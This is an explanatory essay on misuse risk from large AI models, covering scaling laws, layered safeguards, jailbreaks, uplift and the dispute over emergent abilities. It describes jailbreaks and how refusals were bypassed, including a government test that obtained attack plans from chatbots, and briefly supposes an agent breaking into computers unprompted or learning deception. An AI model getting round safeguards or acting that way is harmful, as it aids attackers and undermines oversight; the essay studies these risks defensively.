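# Emergent capabilities and unforeseen jailbreaks as sources of misuse risk in very large AI models

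## Scale, safeguards and misuse risk: the background

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The largest models write software, answer questions in biology and chemistry, and help people plan complicated work. A few users want that help to commit fraud, break into computers or make weapons, and misuse risk is the danger that one of them uses it to do serious harm. Developers add safeguards to withhold such help, but these can fail if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability that nobody predicted or if a user finds an unforeseen way around them.

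*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, separates malicious use of AI from malfunctions and from systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Misuse differs from malfunction in that a person intends the harm. If a criminal tells an AI agent (a model connected to tools such as a web browser, so that it can act as well as write) to break into a hospital's computers, that is misuse. An agent that breaks into the same computers unprompted, as a shortcut on some innocent task, has malfunctioned, even if the damage is identical. Jailbreaks and safeguards against users matter mainly in the first case. The second raises other questions, about supervision and about what training has taught the model to pursue.

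### How developers make a very large model

Developers begin with an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, the process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has learned many kinds of facts, styles and skills because they help it predict text, not because developers selected them.

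The usual measure of pre-training is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a single token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The error is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for one quarter, and zero for a probability of one.

Loss falls as scale grows, where scale means the size of a model and of its training, measured in parameters, data and above all computation. The fall is remarkably regular. Over a wide range it follows a power law,

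$$L(C) \approx a\,C^{-b}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* the computation, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line: every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by the same factor. With *b* at 0.05, to take a round number, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law, and Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, cite curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude. There are limits. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare parameters, data and training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, in which a shortage of one wastes the others, and they point out that the line cannot fall for ever, since text is itself partly unpredictable.

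A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, because the internet contains lists of questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as instructions with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from checking whether the answer is correct. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

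Post-training was once closer to a final refinement of a pre-trained model. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A pre-training loss curve therefore explains less of a model's capability than it did when the first scaling laws appeared.

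### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a user from getting harmful help. The developer Anthropic lists four kinds for Claude Fable 5, a model that returned to service in 2026 after a suspension. They are safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls.

Refusal training changes a model's parameters so that it tends to refuse harmful requests, and the change is copied along with the model. However, as Kumari notes in *Explained* (2026), safety training may not cover every way someone can frame a request. Developers can also intervene earlier by filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists this filtering as a current practice, along with testing before release, which informs the choice of other safeguards but does not block anything by itself.

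A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Kumari reports that in an Anthropic test on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, classifiers cut the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the blocked help, from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic produced this figure itself, and the test used a fixed set of prompts, whereas a determined attacker adapts. Classifiers also block legitimate users. Defenders and attackers both routinely look for weaknesses in software, and Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block even some benign requests unless they look very clearly safe. It calls this over-blocking a safety margin, and made the margin wider than for earlier models.

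Monitoring and account bans act on the user. Reviewing past conversations cannot prevent the first harmful answer, but it can reveal a pattern across requests that look harmless individually, and the developer can then close the account. Access limits act earlier, by restricting who can use the model. Anthropic intends to block requests to develop working attacks on software until it has better ways to limit this help to people it can trust. Specialised biological models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so their safety depends mostly on external controls, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The paper ranks access control highest among these controls because it determines whether a developer can enforce the later safeguards at all.

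Classifiers, monitoring, bans and access limits all depend on the developer keeping the model on computers it controls. The developer cannot enforce any of them on copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Refusal training remains in the downloaded copy, but *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset can break it.

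Every safeguard misses some attacks, so developers use several layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the next. If two layers each miss one attack in ten for unrelated reasons, together they miss one in a hundred. But the reasons may well be related. A disguised request that fools a large language model could also fool a smaller model guarding it, in which case the second layer adds much less protection than this calculation suggests. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, describes the whole field of mitigations as nascent.

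### Jailbreaks and uplift

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards were meant to block. For example, if a bookshop's chatbot must never give away the ending of a detective novel, a customer who learns the murderer's name by presenting the question as a game has jailbroken it.

A jailbreak may work for only one forbidden request, or it may be universal, meaning that it works across a wide range of them. Breadth matters for serious attacks because, as Anthropic observes, when causing harm takes several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

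Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available to them. The chatbot gives the customer no uplift by naming a novel's murderer if an online encyclopaedia already does so, but the uplift is large if the novel comes out next month and the chatbot has the only copy outside the publisher's office.

How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when the company assumes no other tool could, it would have helped an attacker a great deal. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output would give an attacker no added advantage. The Frontier Model Forum's rating scheme for jailbreaks also uses this comparison, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*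 (2026). A technique that gives an attacker no more than existing tools do scores zero for capability gain, though the Forum adds that zero does not mean harmless. Relative measures of this sort can miss an increase in overall risk. If ten rival models all learned to do the same dangerous thing, none would show any uplift over the other nine, but the world would be less safe.

### Why developers expect surprises

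Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic made the best-known early statement of this worry. They wrote that large models show a "paradoxical combination" of predictable loss and unpredictable specific abilities. They compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than any single day. Their clearest example was three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the full 175-billion version got 80 per cent.

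Addition is harmless, so the claim that dangerous capabilities could also emerge is an inference. The wording is suitably cautious: potentially harmful capabilities "may emerge at scale" and "may be difficult to anticipate". Wei and colleagues later defined an emergent ability as one absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Other researchers question whether such jumps are real or result from how tests are scored.

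Ganguli and colleagues also argued, independently of that dispute, that an ability can go unnoticed in a finished model until somebody types the input that draws it out. To demonstrate this, they had language models predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. People did not typically use language models for this task, and Ganguli and colleagues believe nobody should. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a purpose-built scoring program. It was also biased. When the prompt included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

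Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, worked out how to steer the game to any topic they liked. This gave them general use of GPT-3 through a product meant for fantasy adventures. Discovering the overlooked capability was nearly the same as discovering how to get around the restriction.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used these observations to argue for government rules. Their Unexpected Capabilities Problem is that dangerous capabilities "can arise unpredictably and undetected, both during development and after deployment." New capabilities can appear after deployment because elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning that brings out what a model can do, keeps improving. For instance, users found that asking a model to reason step by step could raise its performance. The Deployment Safety Problem is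 that preventing harm from a deployed model is "a continually evolving challenge", since malicious users keep changing their attacks. The first problem makes the second harder, because a developer cannot tailor a safeguard to an ability it does not know about. The third, the Proliferation Problem, is that models spread through open release, imitation and theft. Meta gave researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them publicly.

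The claims are about what can happen. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that emergence was under debate, and wrote that models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities of the severity they feared. That is less certain now. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a capability is much weaker evidence than finding it, but no developer was in that position when GPT-3 gained the ability to add.

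### From capability to harm

For a model to add to the harm that people do, four things have to go wrong in turn:

1. **Capability.** The model is able to give the dangerous help.
2. **Bypass.** Someone gets past the safeguards and obtains it.
3. **Uplift.** The help exceeds what the person's other tools would have given.
4. **Execution.** The person can turn the help into actual damage.

The chance that one would-be attacker succeeds because of the model is roughly the product of the four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Halving any one of them therefore halves the overall chance, and reducing one to zero eliminates it. In practice the probabilities are correlated. A stronger model is more likely to have the capability and to outperform the alternatives, and it also makes execution easier if it can guide the user through the difficult parts. Bengio and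 colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so even a minute share with bad intentions can mean many attempts.

Evidence about one step towards misuse is often mistaken for evidence about all of them. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, published a covert test of four leading chatbots. All of them refused at first, but the investigators used known jailbreak techniques to get an attack plan from every one in under 12 hours. This is direct evidence that the chatbots' safeguards can be bypassed, and the Office's judgement that the plans were viable is evidence about what the models can do. How much the plans added to what a determined person could assemble without a chatbot, and whether that person could carry one out, are separate questions. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*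 (2026), a commentary on the test, concludes that how much the failed refusals matter depends on the other defences behind them, most of which it considers unfinished.

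## Whether capabilities appear suddenly as models grow

Developers usually train small models before a large one and would like to use them to predict what the large one will be able to do. If the ability to write attack software grew steadily with scale, the small models would show early signs of it, and developers could prepare safeguards in time. If the ability appeared suddenly, its absence in every smaller model would offer little reassurance. Researchers have argued since 2022 over which of these happens, and much of the argument is about how they score capability tests.

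### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues described an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a graph, the score stays near the level of random guessing until scale reaches some threshold, then climbs well above chance. They measured scale mainly by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and took most of their examples from results that others had already published.

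One test covered three-digit addition and subtraction, and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² training operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). Results were similar on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects including mathematics, history and law. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did substantially better.

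Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a harder case for forecasters. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. It scored above chance, so more scale was enough.

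However, these thresholds can move. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not, possibly because Google trained it on better data. At first, fine-tuning a model to follow written instructions seemed to work only at 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and OpenAI then trained one with 1.3 billion that human raters scored above much larger models. A threshold therefore depends on the training methods of the time as well as on the ability. An ability that first appears in a huge model on a company's own computers may later appear in a small one that anyone can download.

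### Sharp, unpredicted and unintended

People use "emergent" to make at least three claims, and often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them. The first is that an ability rises sharply over a narrow range of scale. The second is that nobody would have predicted the rise from smaller models. The third is that the developers never set out to teach the ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a list of definitions by Rogers and Luccioni that puts sharpness and unpredictability in a single entry, which shows how easily the two are confused.

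A new capability can be sudden, unpredictable or unintended without being all three. Water boils suddenly at 100 degrees Celsius, but the change is predictable. A child who often hears swearing will learn to swear gradually and predictably, even though nobody intended to teach it.

A sharp rise in capability gives a developer little time between a harmless model and a dangerous one. If the developer didn't predict the rise, no safeguard is ready, even if the rise is slow. The developer may also not test for an unintended ability because nobody thought to look for it.

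### The objection from scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many of the reported jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose a model must produce ten tokens to answer a question, and it gets one point if all ten are right and zero otherwise. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, its chance of earning the point is *p*¹⁰.

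| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

When the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the whole-answer score gains only 11 percentage points, but it gains almost 80 more when that chance rises from 0.80 to 0.99. A researcher who looked only at whole-answer scores would see little improvement and then a sudden jump, even though the model had improved steadily.

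The same result follows from the loss. Since the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{\,n} = e^{-n\ell}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and *ℓ* is the loss on each. An answer twice as long needs half the loss per token to earn the same score. Long answers therefore take off at a larger scale than short ones, even if the loss falls along one smooth power law the whole way. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent. They keep the assumption because the curves it produces resemble the published ones.

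Multiple-choice tests distort results in a different way. The model scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so if that option's probability rises from 10 to 24 per cent, the score stays at 0 as long as another option has a higher probability. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, does reflect such a change.

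Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only entirely correct answers, the models seemed to gain the ability suddenly on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct them, the improvement was smooth. They also asked more questions, because a short test cannot distinguish a model that is right once in a thousand attempts from one that is never right. With the longer test, even the smallest model scored above chance.

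Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests. Of the 39 preferred ways of scoring them, at most five produced anything that looked like a jump. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities, over 92 per cent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's outputs were public, so the researchers could rescore them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Larger networks were steadily better at reconstructing photographs, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

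Luck could account for some jumps as well. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules per task and about ten families of models, and anyone who inspects that many curves will find a few that leap by chance. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at around a million, but their figures multiply to 88,000, which is still plenty.)

This is a strong objection to the claim that abilities appear sharply. It is a partial objection to the claim that they appear unpredictably, since someone who tracked the probability per token and knew the scoring rule could have predicted the rise. It does not address the claim about unintended abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also limit their conclusion to some previously claimed abilities and do not deny that real jumps may exist.

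Wei and colleagues noticed part of the effect a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell as small models grew, even though their test scores stayed near chance. They considered harsh scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on many classification tasks, where a model only picks from a fixed set of answers.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to scoring answers by how many tokens are wrong. A model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one token wrong, yet it is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of their longer test on a logarithmic axis, which makes a climb from under 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent look gradual. That is a fair point about how sharp the climb is, but it matters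 less for prediction. A tiny score that a longer test can detect gives developers the early sign they need, as does a count of wrong tokens that falls before any right answers appear.

Berti and colleagues also object to the cutoff in the BIG-Bench analysis. The score for emergence divides the gap between the best and worst models by the typical step from one size to the next. Models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump, and according to the survey, Schaeffer and colleagues required more than 100. Berti and colleagues are less convincing when they cite French-to-English translation as a jump that still appears with a continuous metric. That metric, BLEU, compares runs of words with a reference translation, and simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that it falls steeply when the error per token rises only slightly.

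### Why harsh scoring may suit misuse

Dangerous capabilities could still appear suddenly even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the scoring. Someone attacking a company's network usually has to get in, find the valuable machines, gain control of them and take something without being stopped. An attacker who can do most of this but not all of it achieves very little, so an all-or-nothing score is the right measure for this kind of harm.

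One simulated cyber attack that evaluators use to test frontier models has 32 steps. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, a model that is 90 per cent reliable at each step completes the whole attack 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent reliability it succeeds 19 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 72 per cent of the time. As reliability rises from 90 to 99 per cent, a test of single steps would show a modest gain of nine points, but an attacker would go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

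The danger can therefore rise abruptly even if nothing abrupt happens inside the model. The remedy is to measure both reliability on single steps, which gives earlier warning and so helps with forecasting, and the share of completed attacks, which shows how much an attacker could do.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently, which real attacks violate in several ways. For example, failures may cluster. In an extreme case, a model might complete all 32 steps on 95 per cent of attempts and none on the rest. Its reliability per step would be 95 per cent, but it would finish the chain 95 per cent of the time rather than 19 per cent.

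Uneven difficulty has the opposite effect. Suppose 31 steps of a task succeed 99 per cent of the time and one succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate per step is about 96 per cent, which would suggest that 29 per cent of attempts at the whole task succeed, but the true figure is 7 per cent. If the attacker already knows how to do the difficult step, the figure rises to 73 per cent. A model with one serious gap can therefore look safe in a test where it works alone and still be very useful to a person who can fill that gap.

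Retries can also raise the success rate. If an agent can tell when a step has failed and try it once more with the same chance of success, each step's reliability rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and the whole chain's success rate rises from 3 to 72 per cent with no change to the model. In practice, the second try may be less likely to succeed, or the first may have alerted the defender. The calculation illustrates how the risk can behave, but it is not a forecast.

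Some misuse does not depend on a chain of steps. Smooth scores describe the risk of mass fraud well, for example, because a fraudster who sends ten thousand messages earns roughly in proportion to the share that work, so a model that writes slightly better messages makes him slightly richer.

### Thresholds that survive smoother scoring

If every jump came from the way answers are scored, a continuous score should remove them all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then gave the models 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size.

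Models of different sizes with the same loss got nearly the same scores. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in two languages. There, models of every size performed no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which they began to improve. Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability on the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. (The Brier score did improve somewhat before the threshold, though they argue that this need not reflect any progress on the task.)

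This counts against the idea that emergence is only a matter of scoring, but it supports the claim that emergence is unpredictable more than the claim that it is sudden. Scores climbed gradually once the loss had fallen below 2.2, but models that had not reached that threshold showed no trend to extrapolate. Someone who already knew the threshold could have predicted the rise from the loss. However, the threshold is specific to one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, and finding it requires models that have already crossed it.

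Loss is also an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. Berti and colleagues cite Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found that after a change in the kind of training text, two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities.

The survey also describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025) with clearer implications for dangerous knowledge. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and trained models on the result. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the models memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. There was a similar threshold in model size. Both thresholds appeared in the loss itself, so harsh scoring cannot have produced them. Detailed instructions for causing serious harm presumably also make up a small share of any training set. If real text behaves like the biographies,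 a small model might memorise none of these instructions while a larger model trained on the same text memorised many. Filtering might then work better than expected, because removing only some of the instructions could bring the share that remained below the threshold.

### Opposite trends inside one average

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for changes in performance within the flat part of the curve. They tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and sorted the questions into ten difficulty groups, using a continuous score based on the probability a model gives to the correct option.

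On the hardest group of questions, performance first got worse as models grew, then improved. On the easiest group, it improved, got worse, and then improved again. In the smaller models these changes roughly cancelled out, so the average barely changed. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions began to improve for the second time. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six sets of questions that had shown emergence.

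One of the hard questions is which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is from cold to hot without external energy. Small models gave it an average probability of 18 per cent, and gave 29 per cent to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't". Wu and Lo think that as models grow, they first get better at answering the question without the negation and only later learn to account for it.

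The evidence that capabilities appear sharply is mixed. Even with the continuous score, overall performance on MMLU and on arithmetic rose steeply after the threshold, but performance on questions in Persian rose smoothly. The claim that the rise is unpredictable has less support. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard groups, using only models below the threshold, and forecast the rise better than a standard method did. But their task was easier than a real forecast, because they located the threshold by eye and chose the shapes of their curves to suit patterns they had already seen.

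*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends routinely looking at easy and hard questions separately before accepting a jump, and checking whether the jump remains under a different scoring rule or prompting method. Few of the claims from 2022 were held to all of these checks.

### The part played by chance

Most graphs of emergence show only one model at each size, so they leave out any variation between models of the same size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. In one task, the models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers.

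At many sizes, some models could handle the longer sums and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model per size might therefore see a failure at one size and a success at the next, and report a jump. On a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same data and settings, one random seed produced a dramatic leap and another a nearly straight line.

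Scoring the models by loss did not remove the clusters, so this is not the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. Success also required a true minimum size. On the addition task, successful models first appeared at three layers, but most models succeeded only at larger sizes. Using the size at which a typical model succeeds would therefore have overestimated the minimum.

Repeating this with a real language model from scratch would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a published model with half a billion parameters, and replaced part of its final layers with random numbers. They then trained it further on mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the models scored near zero on the test. At 10 per cent, they split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25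 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all of them reached roughly the guessing level or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with the 10 per cent mixture.

A model that scores near zero on a four-option test has not learned to give a valid answer. The skill that some seeds acquired and others missed was therefore mostly answering in the right format, which is far from knowing how to make a weapon. The addition models were also tiny. Still, the result supports sharpness for a single model. It also supports unpredictability, since even complete knowledge of a model's size and data may give only a probability that it will have an ability. That probability changes smoothly, but a developer trains its largest model once and cannot repeat the run 80 times to estimate it. A smaller model may lack a dangerous ability because of bad luck in training,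 so its absence is not necessarily evidence that only a much larger model would have it.

This account may also help explain a result that seems to contradict emergence. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two collections of public models, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, on twelve tests. They found curves that rose, dipped and levelled off, but no sharp jumps. If each model either has an ability or lacks it, and the share that have it grows gradually, an average over thousands of models will look smooth. It would also look smooth if every model improved gradually, so these data are consistent with both explanations.

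### Sudden changes during training

Abilities can also appear abruptly while a single model of fixed size trains. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports tests on Pythia, a set of models published with snapshots from throughout training. The tests covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Abilities appeared sharply and at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task depends on. An attention pattern determines which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. These results link the randomness that Zhao and colleagues found to the learning of attention patterns, though again only in small models.

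Hong and Hong (2025) provide weaker evidence in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the training with five seeds. The average length of the correct words it produced stayed near 1.5 characters, then rose to about 2.5 over a fairly short stretch of training. Invented words multiplied at about the same time and then mostly disappeared. The loss fell smoothly throughout.

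Hong and Hong borrow the term "phase transition" from physics, where it describes changes such as water turning to steam, and they argue that their continuous measures rule out an effect of scoring. That seems too strong, because the measures rest on counts of correct words, and they count a word as correct only if every letter is right. Schaeffer and colleagues objected to the same all-or-nothing rule, though for long sums rather than short words. The experiment also used only one size of model, so it provides some evidence of sharp change over time but none about scale.

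Both works still matter to a developer who tests a model partway through training, because the model can acquire an ability soon after the test, and the loss may not reflect the change.

### Abilities nobody set out to teach

The claim that abilities are unintended is much less disputed than the other two, and it holds whether an ability develops gradually or suddenly. Wei and colleagues observed that pre-training does not explicitly include the tasks on which models later do well, and that researchers probably do not know the full range of tasks a model can perform. They thought risks could emerge in the same way, such as unintentional deception or the writing of harmful content.

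Lu and colleagues (2023) concluded that many seemingly separate emergent abilities come from one general skill, picking up a task from examples. They tested four families of models on 22 tasks, in experiments that Berti and colleagues summarise. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did barely better than guessing on all but two tasks. Berti and colleagues doubt that the finding still applies, since later models do far better at mathematics and science. Even if it did, it would offer little reassurance about misuse, because a general skill of that sort works on tasks that no developer has listed.

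Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that test scores cannot establish emergence, whatever the shape of their curve, and that researchers must instead find a simpler mechanism inside the model that explains its behaviour. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and report that nobody has yet applied it to most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei's catalogue. An attacker can use an ability without knowing its mechanism, but knowing the mechanism could help a developer look for an ability that ordinary tests have missed.

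The models in the original dispute are now several generations old, and developers get more of their gains from post-training than they did then. Much of that training is meant to improve particular skills. A company that rewards a model for writing correct code intends it to become a better programmer, and can track its progress on coding tests. But finding mistakes in a program is also part of breaking into one. The company could forecast the coding scores accurately and still not know how good the model would be at break-ins, unless someone had tested for this.

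## Predicting a dangerous capability before a model has it

To forecast what a large model will be able to do, developers usually start with a series of small ones. They fit one formula for how loss falls as computation grows, and another for how a test score rises as loss falls. They then put the computation planned for the large model into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second to get a forecast score.

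### From computation to a score

The most widely used formula for loss treats the size of the model and the amount of data separately:

$$L(N,D) = e + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant *e* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers find *a*, *b*, *α*, *β* and *e* by fitting the formula to small models. The larger the exponents *α* and *β*, the faster the extra loss shrinks. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations.

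If *e* is 1.7, each of the other terms adds 0.3, and both exponents are one third, the loss is 2.3. Making the model eight times larger halves the second term, and using eight times the data halves the third. Doing both reduces the loss to 2.0 and takes 64 times the computation. An infinitely large model trained on the original data would also reduce the loss only to 2.0.

For the score, forecasters often use an S-shaped curve:

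$$s(L) = g + \frac{h}{1+\exp\big(k(L-L_0)\big)}$$

Here *g* is the score from guessing, *h* is the most a model can gain above that, *L*₀ is the loss at which it has gained half of *h*, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a test has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and the ceiling is 90, *L*₀ is 2.0 and *k* is 10. At a loss of 2.0 the model should score 57.5 per cent. If its loss turns out to be 2.1, it will score only 42.5, so an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss leads to an error of 15 points in the predicted score.

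Between losses of 2.3 and 2.4, the same error would matter much less, about 2 points, but the flat curve there causes a worse problem. If every small model has a loss of 2.3 or more, they all score within about 3 points of guessing, so a forecaster has almost no evidence of where the curve will turn upwards.

### Errors in the loss forecast

The loss formula is the more reliable of the two, but only if researchers choose good training settings for the small models, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, then checked its forecasts on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't get a usable fit. With 64, the trend was visible but the formula extrapolated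 poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A forecaster who tries too few combinations may mistake the effect of bad settings for the effect of small size.

The successful forecast reached a model about eight times larger than the largest one in the fit. Forecasting further was much harder. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because each sample gave a very different estimate of *e*. Small models have losses far above *e*, so it is hard to estimate from them. A leading developer can fit the formula to larger models, which are easier to tune, but training one model with a billion parameters takes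 as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million.

### Why scores stray from the loss

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, a developer still has to predict the model's test score from that loss. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss scored about the same regardless of size, but they trained all the models on the same text. Lourie and colleagues (2026) also rely on this relationship between loss and score, and warn that it doesn't hold when the training data changes. Developers change their data, often to improve a particular skill. If a company added more code to its training data, its next model could be better at writing attack software than earlier models with the same loss.

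A forecaster also cannot assume that test scores will follow the expected curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Some of the other 61 per cent may follow a different regular curve, but a forecaster would have to know which curve before the large model existed.

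*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces a weakness of multiple-choice tests. Loss depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer, but the score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2 per cent and the most likely wrong option 1 per cent, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. It gets the question right. A larger model might give them 20 and 30 per cent. It gets the question wrong, even though its probability for the right answer is ten times higher.

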